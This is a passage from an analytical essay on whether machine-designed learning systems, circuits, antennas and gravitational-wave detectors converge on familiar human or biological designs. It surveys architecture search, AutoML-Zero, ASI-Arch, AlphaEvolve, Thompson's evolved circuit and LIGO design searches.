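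In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or close one eye. The retrained network has no symmetry until its last layer, and changing a weight only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's representation unified and factored, because it stores each regularity once and keeps distinct features separate, and they call the retrained network's representation fractured and entangled.

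Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence about current models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors fade as models grow, but argue that the fracture could remain. The skull is also a toy case, because the network has only one picture to learn and learning about faces in general would not help it do so. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers do keep independent parts of their data in separate directions.

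The difference matters when a network learns something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the V-shaped function y = k|x|. A network built by hand can calculate it as k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)], so the single weight k sets the slope of both arms. Retraining this network on a new slope for the right arm alone changes the left arm to match, and retraining it on the original slope restores both. An ordinary trained network has no such link between the arms, and its left arm deteriorates with repeated retraining. The hand-built network kept its advantage only when the new slope was close to the old one, because a large change broke the link.

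Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to copy the unified representation, which reduced forgetting. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that is meant to produce unified representations without a model to copy. If these methods work at scale, designers could choose a network's internal representation without changing its behavior. An AI system that designs other AI systems would have a practical reason to choose differently from today's engineers, because a network that doesn't forget could keep learning after its release.

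### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, that fire when an animal reaches certain places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think they help with path integration, which means tracking position from one's own speed and direction. In 2018, two teams reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. This looked like excellent evidence of convergence, because training on the task seemed to produce an unusual and specific feature of the brain that no one had designed into the networks.

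Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged that reading in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training networks under many different settings. Nearly all of the networks learned to track position, but hardly any developed grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues later argued in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that grids appeared only when researchers had inserted them by means unrelated to path integration. The networks that developed grids had to output their position through simulated cells that the researchers had designed, and whether grids appeared depended largely on the shape of those cells' responses.

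In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defend the original finding with a theory of when grids should form. The mathematics resembles that of spots and stripes on animal skins. Hexagons are the stable pattern if units can't have negative activity and if the simulated cells excite at short range and inhibit at slightly longer range. The first condition is reasonable for a brain, because neurons can't fire at negative rates, but an artificial network need not obey it.

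Both sides find that grids depend on conditions beyond the task, but they disagree about whether those conditions are natural. *Hexagons all the way down* calls the link between grids and path integration in the early models weak, but reports that networks produce much better grids when the objective also requires them to preserve distances and angles. In one model, every unit became grid-like. Grids may therefore be a good solution to a harder problem than the one the early networks were trained on.

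The dispute points to a problem with how researchers collect examples of convergence. A team that hopes to find a feature of the brain in a network will naturally adjust the network's settings until the feature appears, then publish that network. The network then resembles the brain partly because the team knew what to look for. A fair count has to include the networks that do the task just as well without the feature.

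### Copying from human text

Cannell also has a reason to expect familiar minds that doesn't rely on physics. Engineers can make one network imitate another by training it on the other's inputs and outputs, a method called distillation. Cannell argues that training a language model on the internet does the same with people, because the text is a vast record of the outputs of human minds. The model becomes a partial copy of those minds, with many of their habits and biases. The number of other possible minds then doesn't matter, because training steers the model toward the small subset that resemble human ones. Pope, whose argument about likely minds also relies on training data, notes that most of that data comes from Common Crawl, a single collection of web pages.

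This is a convincing explanation of why language models seem human. But the models inherit the likeness from human text, which in biology would make it homology, so it is not evidence either way on whether physical limits force minds into similar forms. Companies train on human text because it is plentiful, cheap and full of knowledge, but no law of nature requires a learning system to start with it.

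The copy may also resemble the original less closely on the inside than Cannell's argument needs. Kumar and colleagues compare the bred skull network to a human brain and the retrained one to a language model that imitates the brain's outputs. They call the analogy imperfect, but the two networks show that distillation can reproduce behavior exactly and still result in a very different internal structure. Two systems that behave alike on all the training data could behave differently in situations the data never covered, or once they start to learn from new experience.

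Experiments with games suggest how training without human data affects what networks learn. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained one Go network on records of human games and another of the same design only through self-play. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human professionals' moves, but within a day it was beating the network trained on human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, still represented many concepts that human players use, such as which side is ahead in pieces. The rules of chess are enough to explain this convergence.

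Cannell's argument should therefore weaken as AI systems learn more from simulations and experiments. Human influence would fade more slowly if the systems learned from one another, because a model trained on an older model's writing still learns indirectly from human text. It would fade faster if they kept only the outputs that passed some test, such as programs that work or proofs that are correct, since an output can pass whether or not a person would have thought of it.

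*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined convergence in models that predict the results of actions. A future system that learned through cameras would probably still develop edge detectors, because its images would be full of edges. One that learned from particle detectors or gene sequences would find different regularities in its data and might have no use for edge detectors. Cannell lists susceptibility to flattery among the human traits of language models, but a system that learned from physics experiments would have no obvious reason to acquire it.

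## Learning systems designed by automated search

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but people chose its network design and learning rule. Having a program choose those too is a more direct test of whether efficient learning systems have to resemble existing ones. Researchers have run searches of this kind for about a decade. How much each search shows depends on what it could change, because a search that can only rearrange the parts of a transformer will produce a variant of the transformer.

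### Searching among human parts

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one network to propose designs for others. Their work began the modern field of neural architecture search. The first methods trained every candidate in full and needed thousands of GPU-days. To save time, later methods searched only for the design of a small block, called a cell, and built the whole network from copies of it.

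*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether the field's sophisticated methods did better than picking designs at random. One of its two tasks was to find a cell for predicting text. The cell has eight steps, and each step applies one of four simple functions to the output of one earlier step. The first step has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, which allows 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, cells. All of them are recurrent, so no search of this space could have found attention.

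Li and Talwalkar tested a random search that stopped unpromising candidate designs early. On text, it nearly matched ENAS, a leading search method, with a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 (lower perplexity means better prediction). On an image task, its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. A third method, DARTS, did better than this random search. But when all the random candidates shared one set of weights, random search beat DARTS on text and roughly matched it on images.

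So within these human-chosen families, many designs work about equally well, and efficiency doesn't determine the details. This is evidence against Cannell's and Pope's premise that few designs are efficient, but only at a fine level of detail, and it doesn't cover designs outside the families. The published results were also hard to check. Li and Talwalkar found that none of 12 recent papers on new search methods supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

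### Starting from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that human-designed parts bias a search toward human-designed algorithms, so they gave their search almost none. Each candidate was a short program with three parts: Setup, which prepares the memory; Predict, which takes an example and outputs a predicted label; and Learn, which receives the correct label and can change the memory. The programs could use 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, all of a kind typically learned by the end of high school. The team deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

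The search worked by mutation and selection:

1. Start with a population of 100 to 1,000 empty programs.
2. Pick ten at random and copy the one that learns best.
3. Usually, change the copy at random, by adding or deleting an instruction, altering one, or rewriting a whole part.
4. Add the copy to the population, remove the oldest program and repeat.

Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and a typical run used 100 to 1,000 cores for five days, for a total of about 90 billion to 4 trillion programs. Random search had little chance of success, since good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹².

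Starting from nothing, the search arrived at two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. This is less mysterious than it sounds for a language without derivatives. Take the simplest learner, which predicts p = w·x, the sum of its inputs x times its weights w. If the right answer is y, the squared error is (y − p)², and its slope with respect to weight w_i is −2(y − p)x_i. A small step downhill is therefore

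w ← w + η(y − p)x

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With one input of 2, a weight of 1 and a right answer of 6, the prediction is 2 and the error is 4. If η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 4 × 2 to 1.8, and the next prediction is 3.6. A program needs only four instructions for this: subtract, multiply, multiply again and add. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the rule in 1960, and it is now often called the delta rule. Training a second layer takes a few more instructions of the same sort.

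The labels in the two-layer experiment came from other neural networks with random weights, so a neural network was the natural answer. Real and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on small photographs, with a larger set of operations. Its best programs outperformed a neural network trained by gradient descent. They multiplied inputs by one another, rescaled each gradient to a standard size and averaged the weights during training, all techniques that researchers already used. When data was scarce, the search produced something like dropout, a standard method that randomly disturbs a network to keep it from memorizing its examples. When training had to be fast, it produced programs that took smaller steps over time.

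On a task with ten kinds of object instead of two, the programs tended to set their step size from the average of their own weights. This puzzled the team, and the paper doesn't explain why it helped.

This rediscovery of gradient descent is the best evidence of convergence from any automated search. The search wasn't given known learning algorithms, and its building blocks were much simpler than a complete neural network. But heat and memory bandwidth had little influence on the result, because the search selected programs for accuracy on ordinary processors. Gradient descent probably recurs because it is short and improves every weight at once. Minsky had similarly concluded from his simplest Turing machines that simple procedures are likely to recur.

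The search also shows that good designs can be very rare, but not that they are all alike. Mutation finds short programs first, and the programs in this search had to learn from inputs of only 8 to 256 numbers. The search could not have found a learning system that takes ten thousand instructions to describe and does nothing useful until all of them are in place. Human researchers also have difficulty finding such systems, but a better designer might not.

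### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In most standard reinforcement learning methods, an agent learns to predict the total reward it will receive from now on, called the value. It uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, which is called temporal-difference learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to such basic ideas.

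Five years later, a Google DeepMind team with several of the same members published a much larger attempt in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). They gave each agent some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, used the agent's outputs and rewards to determine what the agent should learn. The meta-network's weights started out random, so its learning rule did too. Hundreds of agents then learned to play different video games under the same rule. The computer worked backward through the agents' learning to calculate how each of the meta-network's weights had affected their success, and adjusted the weights accordingly.

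The search found the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. The rule also worked on two sets of games that the search had not used, and for agents with more weights and more data than those in the search. Adding those two sets to the training produced a stronger rule, Disco103. The DeepMind team tested both rules on three further games, including NetHack, a complex dungeon game. The rules beat or rivaled the best human-designed ones on a range of tests.

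The unlabeled outputs came to carry information about large rewards coming up soon and about how undecided the agent would be in its later choices. Neither is a value in the usual sense, so this part of the design was new in kind. But the *Nature* paper also reports that the rule corrects its predictions using later predictions, a central idea in human-designed algorithms.

The researchers can't explain the rule as fully as a designer can explain an equation. The rule is a neural network, so they had to study it much as neuroscientists study a brain, by checking what its activity correlates with. These correlations show what the outputs track, but not why tracking those things makes an agent learn faster.

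However, much of the design stayed fixed. The agents were conventional neural networks, and gradient descent trained both them and the meta-network. The unfamiliar result appeared in what an agent learns from its experience, which Oh and colleagues had left to the search.

### AI agents as designers

Newer searches replace random mutation with language models that propose ideas, write code and interpret the results. The best-known is ASI-Arch, which a group based mainly in Shanghai announced in July 2025. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* reported 106 new designs, and a revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 105.

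ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that doesn't simply add each new value to its memory table. DeltaNet first looks up what the table already holds for the new key and then stores only the correction:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule again, with the table S in place of the weights, the key k as the input and the value v as the right answer. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use later versions of it.

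The language models could rewrite this layer freely in code. They ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of those designs with 340 million weights, and 105 passed. It then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The search took about 20,000 GPU hours. The best design averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a human-designed state-space model.

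A gain of one percentage point is hard to tell from chance because Xu and colleagues give one score per design and no margin of error. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored lowest, at 50.46%, although its designers had introduced it as an improvement on both DeltaNet and Mamba2. If chance can produce that reversal, it can also produce a one-point gain. On six tests not used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of only 0.29 points. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed the gap.

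The finalists have familiar designs. Each sends information along several parallel paths and uses learned gates to control how much it keeps from each path. Across all 105 designs, gates and convolutions (filters that slide along the text) were the most common components, while ideas borrowed from physics were rare. Xu and colleagues compare this to how human scientists build on proven techniques.

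But the rules of the search made results that resembled human designs very likely. The models could consult about 150 summaries drawn from 100 human papers. A third of each design's score came from a language model, which rated it on a scale from 1 to 10 where two human designs, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, counted as 5 and 10. The system stopped any candidate that trained at less than half DeltaNet's speed. It also rejected any candidate whose error was more than 10% lower than DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it must be looking ahead in the text. This was a sensible precaution, but it would also have rejected a real breakthrough.

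Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the ideas in all 1,773 designs by origin. It traced 51.7% to the human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from neither was 6.6%. The sorting is rough, but it suggests that most of the similarity to human designs comes from copying, which biologists would call homology rather than convergence. A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. It reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs for its architecture search, so that search isn't an independent case.

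Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful search, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, which appeared in October 2026. They used 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, and gave each one the background of a different scientific field. The agents could change how the layer's memory stores, updates and retrieves information, but not the network's depth, width or other layers. Any design also had to be trainable in parallel and take less than 1.2 times as long per training step as the starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2. Current chips therefore helped set the limits of the search.

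In 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 designs that the team could train and test. The best one adds a single vector to the memory table's answer, and this vector is the same whatever the key, like the a in y = a + bx. When a prediction is wrong, the vector takes up part of the error first and the table fits the rest.

The agents reached this in stages. One with a background in linear attention added the vector, based on a published idea. Two others refined it. One of their versions updated the table before the vector, which improved text prediction but worsened retrieval and reasoning. That result led a fourth agent, specializing in predictive representations, to reverse the order. A person can follow every step of this reasoning, and the result is a modest variation on a known layer.

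At 1.3 billion weights, with equal training computation, the new design lowered perplexity on one body of text from 16.05 to 15.74 and raised common-sense accuracy from 52.65% to 54.53%. Its advantage at finding facts planted in a long text shrank from 4 points at 150 million weights to 0.4 points at 1.3 billion.

Liu and colleagues had suspected that agents with the same habits of reasoning would keep returning to the same ideas. Without the assigned backgrounds, the agents found their best design in round 22 of 80, and its gain on the team's combined score was about half as large as with the backgrounds. The team ran each arrangement only once, so luck could account for some of the difference. Still, copies of one model may propose similar designs because they learned from the same papers, and an observer could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that physical or computational limits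 force those designs.

### Making the same computation faster

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, has had a greater practical effect than any of these searches. Language models propose changes to existing code, an automatic test scores each result, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Engineers mark which parts of the code the models may change.

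AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the training of Google's Gemini models, which sped up the operation by 23% and shortened training by about 1%. It also found a new rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In an arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU, it removed unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

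All of these designs produce real savings, and people can read and check them. Google preferred the scheduling rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could understand it and predict what it would do. But the multiplication code and the circuit had to give the same answers as the versions they replaced. A search with that requirement can change how a machine carries out a computation, but it can't discover that a different computation would learn better.

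### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

The companies with the most computing power run the searches that would matter most but publish the least about them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore know something about the pace of this research but almost nothing about the designs.

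In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates how much faster algorithms and network designs would have to improve for the pace of AI progress to double. A model's capability depends on its training computation times a "compute multiplier", the gain from these improvements. Suppose that multipliers used to supply 60% of progress and computation 40%. If the pace doubles while computation grows as before, the multipliers' contribution has to rise from 0.6 to 1.6 units, which is 2.7 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the removed evidence, gives a range of 2.5 to 3.

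Training could become three times as efficient through one new design or through 28 refinements of 4% each, since 1.04²⁸ is about 3. The multiplier alone is therefore not enough to identify the kind of improvement that produced it.

The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR credits AI with about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half after counting the extra computing power Anthropic would have had reason to buy for experiments. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress jumped similarly in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 might be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with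 reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up is weak evidence about AI systems as designers.

### New forms or refinement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This fits Forethought's view that most of the remaining room for improvement is in software.

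Kaplan's own examples point mainly to better training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction after pretraining (the first stage, on existing text), yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In each case, reinforcement learning after pretraining made much of the difference. That stage can greatly change how a model works, but it doesn't require a new kind of network, and people had developed reinforcement learning decades earlier.

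Over a longer period, one change of architecture, from recurrent networks to transformers, seems to have mattered more than all the refinements. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could attribute less than a hundredfold of that gain to improvements that show up in small models. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. A decade of steady refinement is weak evidence that no other change of that size is possible.

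This also casts doubt on searches that rely on small training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented but realistic example in which a mixture of experts makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times. ASI-Arch first tested its designs on runs of about 10¹⁷ operations, nearly a billion times smaller than the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions. A design that did slightly worse at that size but much better at full scale would have failed the first round.

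Only a few companies can afford to search at full scale, and they have strong commercial reasons to hide any new design they find. The familiar designs in the public record therefore come from searches that were too small, too restricted or too dependent on human papers to find much else. AutoML-Zero, the main search to avoid the last two problems, converged on a learning rule from 1960.

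## Circuits, antennas and detectors designed by machines

A computer can often predict from known physics how a circuit, antenna or optical instrument will perform, even if no engineer would have drawn it. New kinds of learning systems are harder to judge, because nobody can calculate in advance how well they will learn, so a search has to train each candidate. Several of the best-known machine-designed devices don't look much like human ones, which is evidence against the idea that shared physical limits produce familiar shapes.

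### An evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved on a real chip, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, outputting 5 volts for one and zero for the other. Thompson supplied no outside timing parts and no clock, which would have made the task easy. The cells pass a signal on within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

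The search ran as follows:

1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string sets the functions and connections of 100 cells.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone, and measure how much the average output differs between the two.
3. Keep the best string and fill the other 49 places by combining and mutating the better ones.
4. Repeat for 5,000 generations.

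At five seconds per test, this took about two weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect. During the run, the circuits used their logic gates as analog amplifiers, producing signals that Thompson thought "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without harming the circuit. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one of these few constant still badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, interactions that digital designers try to prevent.

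The circuit worked across the range of about 10 °C to which it had been exposed during evolution. At 23.5 °C and 43 °C, its output flickered for one of the two tones. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The paper reports only this move within one chip, although Thompson expected the circuit to fail on other chips and retellings often say that it did. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but the paper includes no conventional circuit for comparison. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unfamiliar designs can work, but weaker evidence that they are more efficient.

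### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites in March 2006. Their antennas had to send a circularly polarized wave, whose electric field turns like a corkscrew, over a wide angle. In *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2004) describe doing this across a wide range of frequencies as especially demanding. The mission's contractor designed a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires spiral around a common axis.

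The NASA team's first evolved antenna had four symmetrical arms. A change of launch vehicle then put the satellites into a much lower orbit, which changed the antenna's requirements. According to NASA Tech Briefs, the team changed little except the formula for scoring designs, and within a month it had built and tested two new prototypes. The one that flew, a single wire bent at odd angles, was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

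Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a mock-up, two helices were 38% efficient, a helix and an evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna also worked without the phasing circuit that the helix uses to stagger the signals to its wires. This is better evidence than Thompson's that an odd shape can be efficient, because it includes a comparison with a professional design for the same mission. But human engineers might have been able to design a better antenna than this one contractor's helix.

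Designers find it hard to calculate by hand how electromagnetic waves interact with a spacecraft's body, but a program can include the body in its simulation. Antennas designed by people may look tidy partly because tidy shapes are easier to analyze.

### Wireless chips and near-equal designs

Wireless chips combine ordinary transistor circuits with shaped pieces of metal, such as antennas, filters and power splitters, that guide radio waves. Engineers usually build these pieces from standard templates. In December 2024, researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* that replaces the templates with a grid of pixels, each either filled with metal or left empty.

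*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* outlines the method. The team simulated many pixel patterns and trained a neural network to predict a pattern's electrical behavior, which is much faster than simulating it. An evolutionary search then started with 4,000 random patterns, used the network to find those with predicted behavior closest to the target, changed them at random to make another 4,000, and repeated. A design 300 micrometers across has 225 pixels and so about 5 × 10⁶⁷ possible patterns. Producing one took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

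The team built a handful of the designs, which performed much as the network had predicted. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said of such structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* cites a later essay by Sengupta in reporting that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The university's announcement, carried by Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), gives no figures for the improvement and says that the system sometimes produces faulty arrangements, which human designers have to correct.

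A pattern like a QR code may be one of a vast number of answers that work about equally well, rather than the one best answer to a hard problem. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer*. They simulated 500,000 random antennas, each with 60 of its 100 pixels filled, and only 0.69% worked in two frequency bands. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to fill 60 of 100 pixels, so that share amounts to about 10²⁶ antennas.

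The team then trained a transformer to draw antennas pixel by pixel for a requested pair of frequency bands. Two successful designs for the same request differed in 45% of their pixels on average, nearly as much as two random patterns with 60 filled pixels, which differ in 48%. The team also built three different antennas for a single band at 6 gigahertz. They worked best at 5.99, 6.01 and 6.02 gigahertz and had similar signal strength, but the widest bandwidth was 38% greater than the narrowest.

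Yun and colleagues also tried several versions of an older search method called particle swarm optimization. The successful designs from any one version differed from one another in only 9% to 27% of their pixels. The search had explored only a small share of the workable designs, so someone who saw only its results might have wrongly concluded that the physics allowed few solutions.

However, Yun and colleagues counted any antenna that met a fixed standard as a success, whereas Cannell's and Pope's premise that few designs are efficient is about the best designs. A stricter standard would leave fewer successful antennas, and those might be more alike. The pixel antennas show that many different designs can meet a fixed standard, but they don't show that many can come close to a physical limit.

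### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometers long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. The difference affects how the two beams reinforce or cancel each other when they recombine.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) describe a search for better detector layouts. They estimate that one laser and ten mirrors or beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, not counting differences in distance and reflectivity. To avoid testing layouts one by one, they used a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has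 the same effect as no mirror, so the program could change the layout gradually by adjusting numbers such as reflectivity. The largest grid had 463 adjustable numbers.

Krenn and colleagues' program, Urania, ran a thousand searches in parallel. Each made small changes that improved a simulated detector, while other routines removed parts that did nothing useful. The work used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. The researchers had first tuned Voyager's settings for each scientific goal, so these gains came from new layouts and not just better settings.

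The largest gains in sensitivity were between 2.2-fold and 5.3-fold, depending on the goal. A fourfold gain lets a detector pick up signals from four times as far away, and so from 64 times the volume of space. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari estimated that the program's ideas would have made LIGO only 10% to 15% more sensitive if they had been available when it was built. The larger figures compare simulated designs at selected frequencies and leave out heat noise in the mirrors.

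That omission matters because some simplified designs had unacceptable heat noise until the team lengthened their shortest cavities, the spaces in which light bounces between mirrors. The all-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full advantage at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* gives a more optimistic assessment of heat noise, but it lists other kinds of noise that the search left out and states that nobody has built any of the designs.

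Adhikari said that the program's first outputs "looked like alien things or AI things", without symmetry. After months of simplification and analysis, the team could explain three of the designs:

- The all-purpose design adds a three-kilometer cavity between the arms and the light detector. It appears to use a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.
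- The design for supernovae sends light into a short cavity between 10-gram mirrors. The light pushes the mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew of a simpler version of this effect.
- The design for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was the least intuitive. Making it simple enough to explain halved its sensitivity.

Most of the designs the team examined also had an L-shaped layout in which light enters each arm from the side, whereas LIGO's light comes from one laser through a central beam splitter. Krenn and colleagues calculate that this layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does. This is weak evidence of convergence because all the designs came from one program, but it illustrates a possibility the seven-step reply leaves out. Even if few designs are efficient, people may not have found them yet,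 so machine-designed systems could resemble one another without resembling anything familiar.

Another program from Mario Krenn's group found a way to entangle two particles that had never interacted, with a simpler setup than the standard one from 1993. Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong, but a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and showed that it worked.

### What allowed the strange designs

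Krenn and colleagues expect searches like theirs to succeed wherever a problem has an enormous number of possible designs, a clear goal, and a reliable and reasonably fast simulator. The simulator matters because rules of thumb don't help much in judging an unfamiliar design. It also has to be thorough. When Urania checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it produced detectors that worked only at those frequencies. Thompson avoided simulation errors by testing on the chip itself, but the circuit came to depend on that chip's temperature.

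Designers of learning systems have no equally good test, because results from small training runs don't always hold at full scale. A cautious AI that designs them might therefore keep to designs whose behavior it can predict. If it learned to predict full-scale results using little compute, it could explore a much wider range of designs.

The searches didn't have to produce designs that people could understand or that had separate parts for separate jobs. But people chose the materials, so the unfamiliar layouts were made from familiar things. Thompson's program could only rearrange logic cells, and Urania could only arrange lasers, mirrors and other standard optical parts.

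Future detector searches may have less freedom. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes IfoScout, which can also handle choices such as materials but keeps its designs within limits that people set. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) points out that a real detector must tolerate manufacturing errors, and checking this takes thousands of computationally demanding simulations. Such requirements would rule out many delicate designs, but a strange design can also be sturdy. To evolve sturdy circuits, Thompson proposed testing each one on about ten chips from different batches and at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on every chip would survive.

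### Modularity and maintenance

Unlike an antenna, which has one narrow job, a large learning system has many, and its makers have to build it, find its faults and extend it. Thompson explains that this leads human engineers to modular designs because nobody can keep track of every physical interaction in a large circuit. They divide the circuit into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect one another, and build larger parts from those.

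A machine that could keep track of more interactions would need modularity less. But in 1962 the economist Herbert Simon gave a reason for modularity that doesn't depend on understanding. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when interrupted. A watchmaker who must add all the parts in one go succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. One who first makes stable units of ten parts completes each unit in about nine out of ten attempts.

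Modularity helps any designer that makes mistakes, because a fault in a modular system spoils less of the work. How small the modules need to be depends on how often faults occur. If the chance of an interruption were one in a million per part, the first watchmaker would succeed 99.9% of the time. A more reliable designer could therefore use much larger and more tangled modules than people do.

Experiments with simulated evolution support two other reasons for modularity. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits for goals that kept changing but shared the same subproblems. The circuits became modular, whereas those evolved for a fixed goal usually didn't. In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues found that networks also became modular when they were penalized for each connection, even if the goal stayed the same. The second result is especially relevant to brains and chips, which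 both use much of their energy moving signals.

This is the best reason to doubt that large AI systems will be as strange as Thompson's circuit, but it supports only a weak kind of resemblance. Bird forebrains, AI chips and transformers all have repeated or specialized parts, and a successor could be just as modular without sharing any of those parts. The contents of a module can also be strange. A transformer's repeated layers are easy to draw, but its trained weights come from a search that uses a quick test, doesn't require people to understand the result, and has many solutions that work about equally well.

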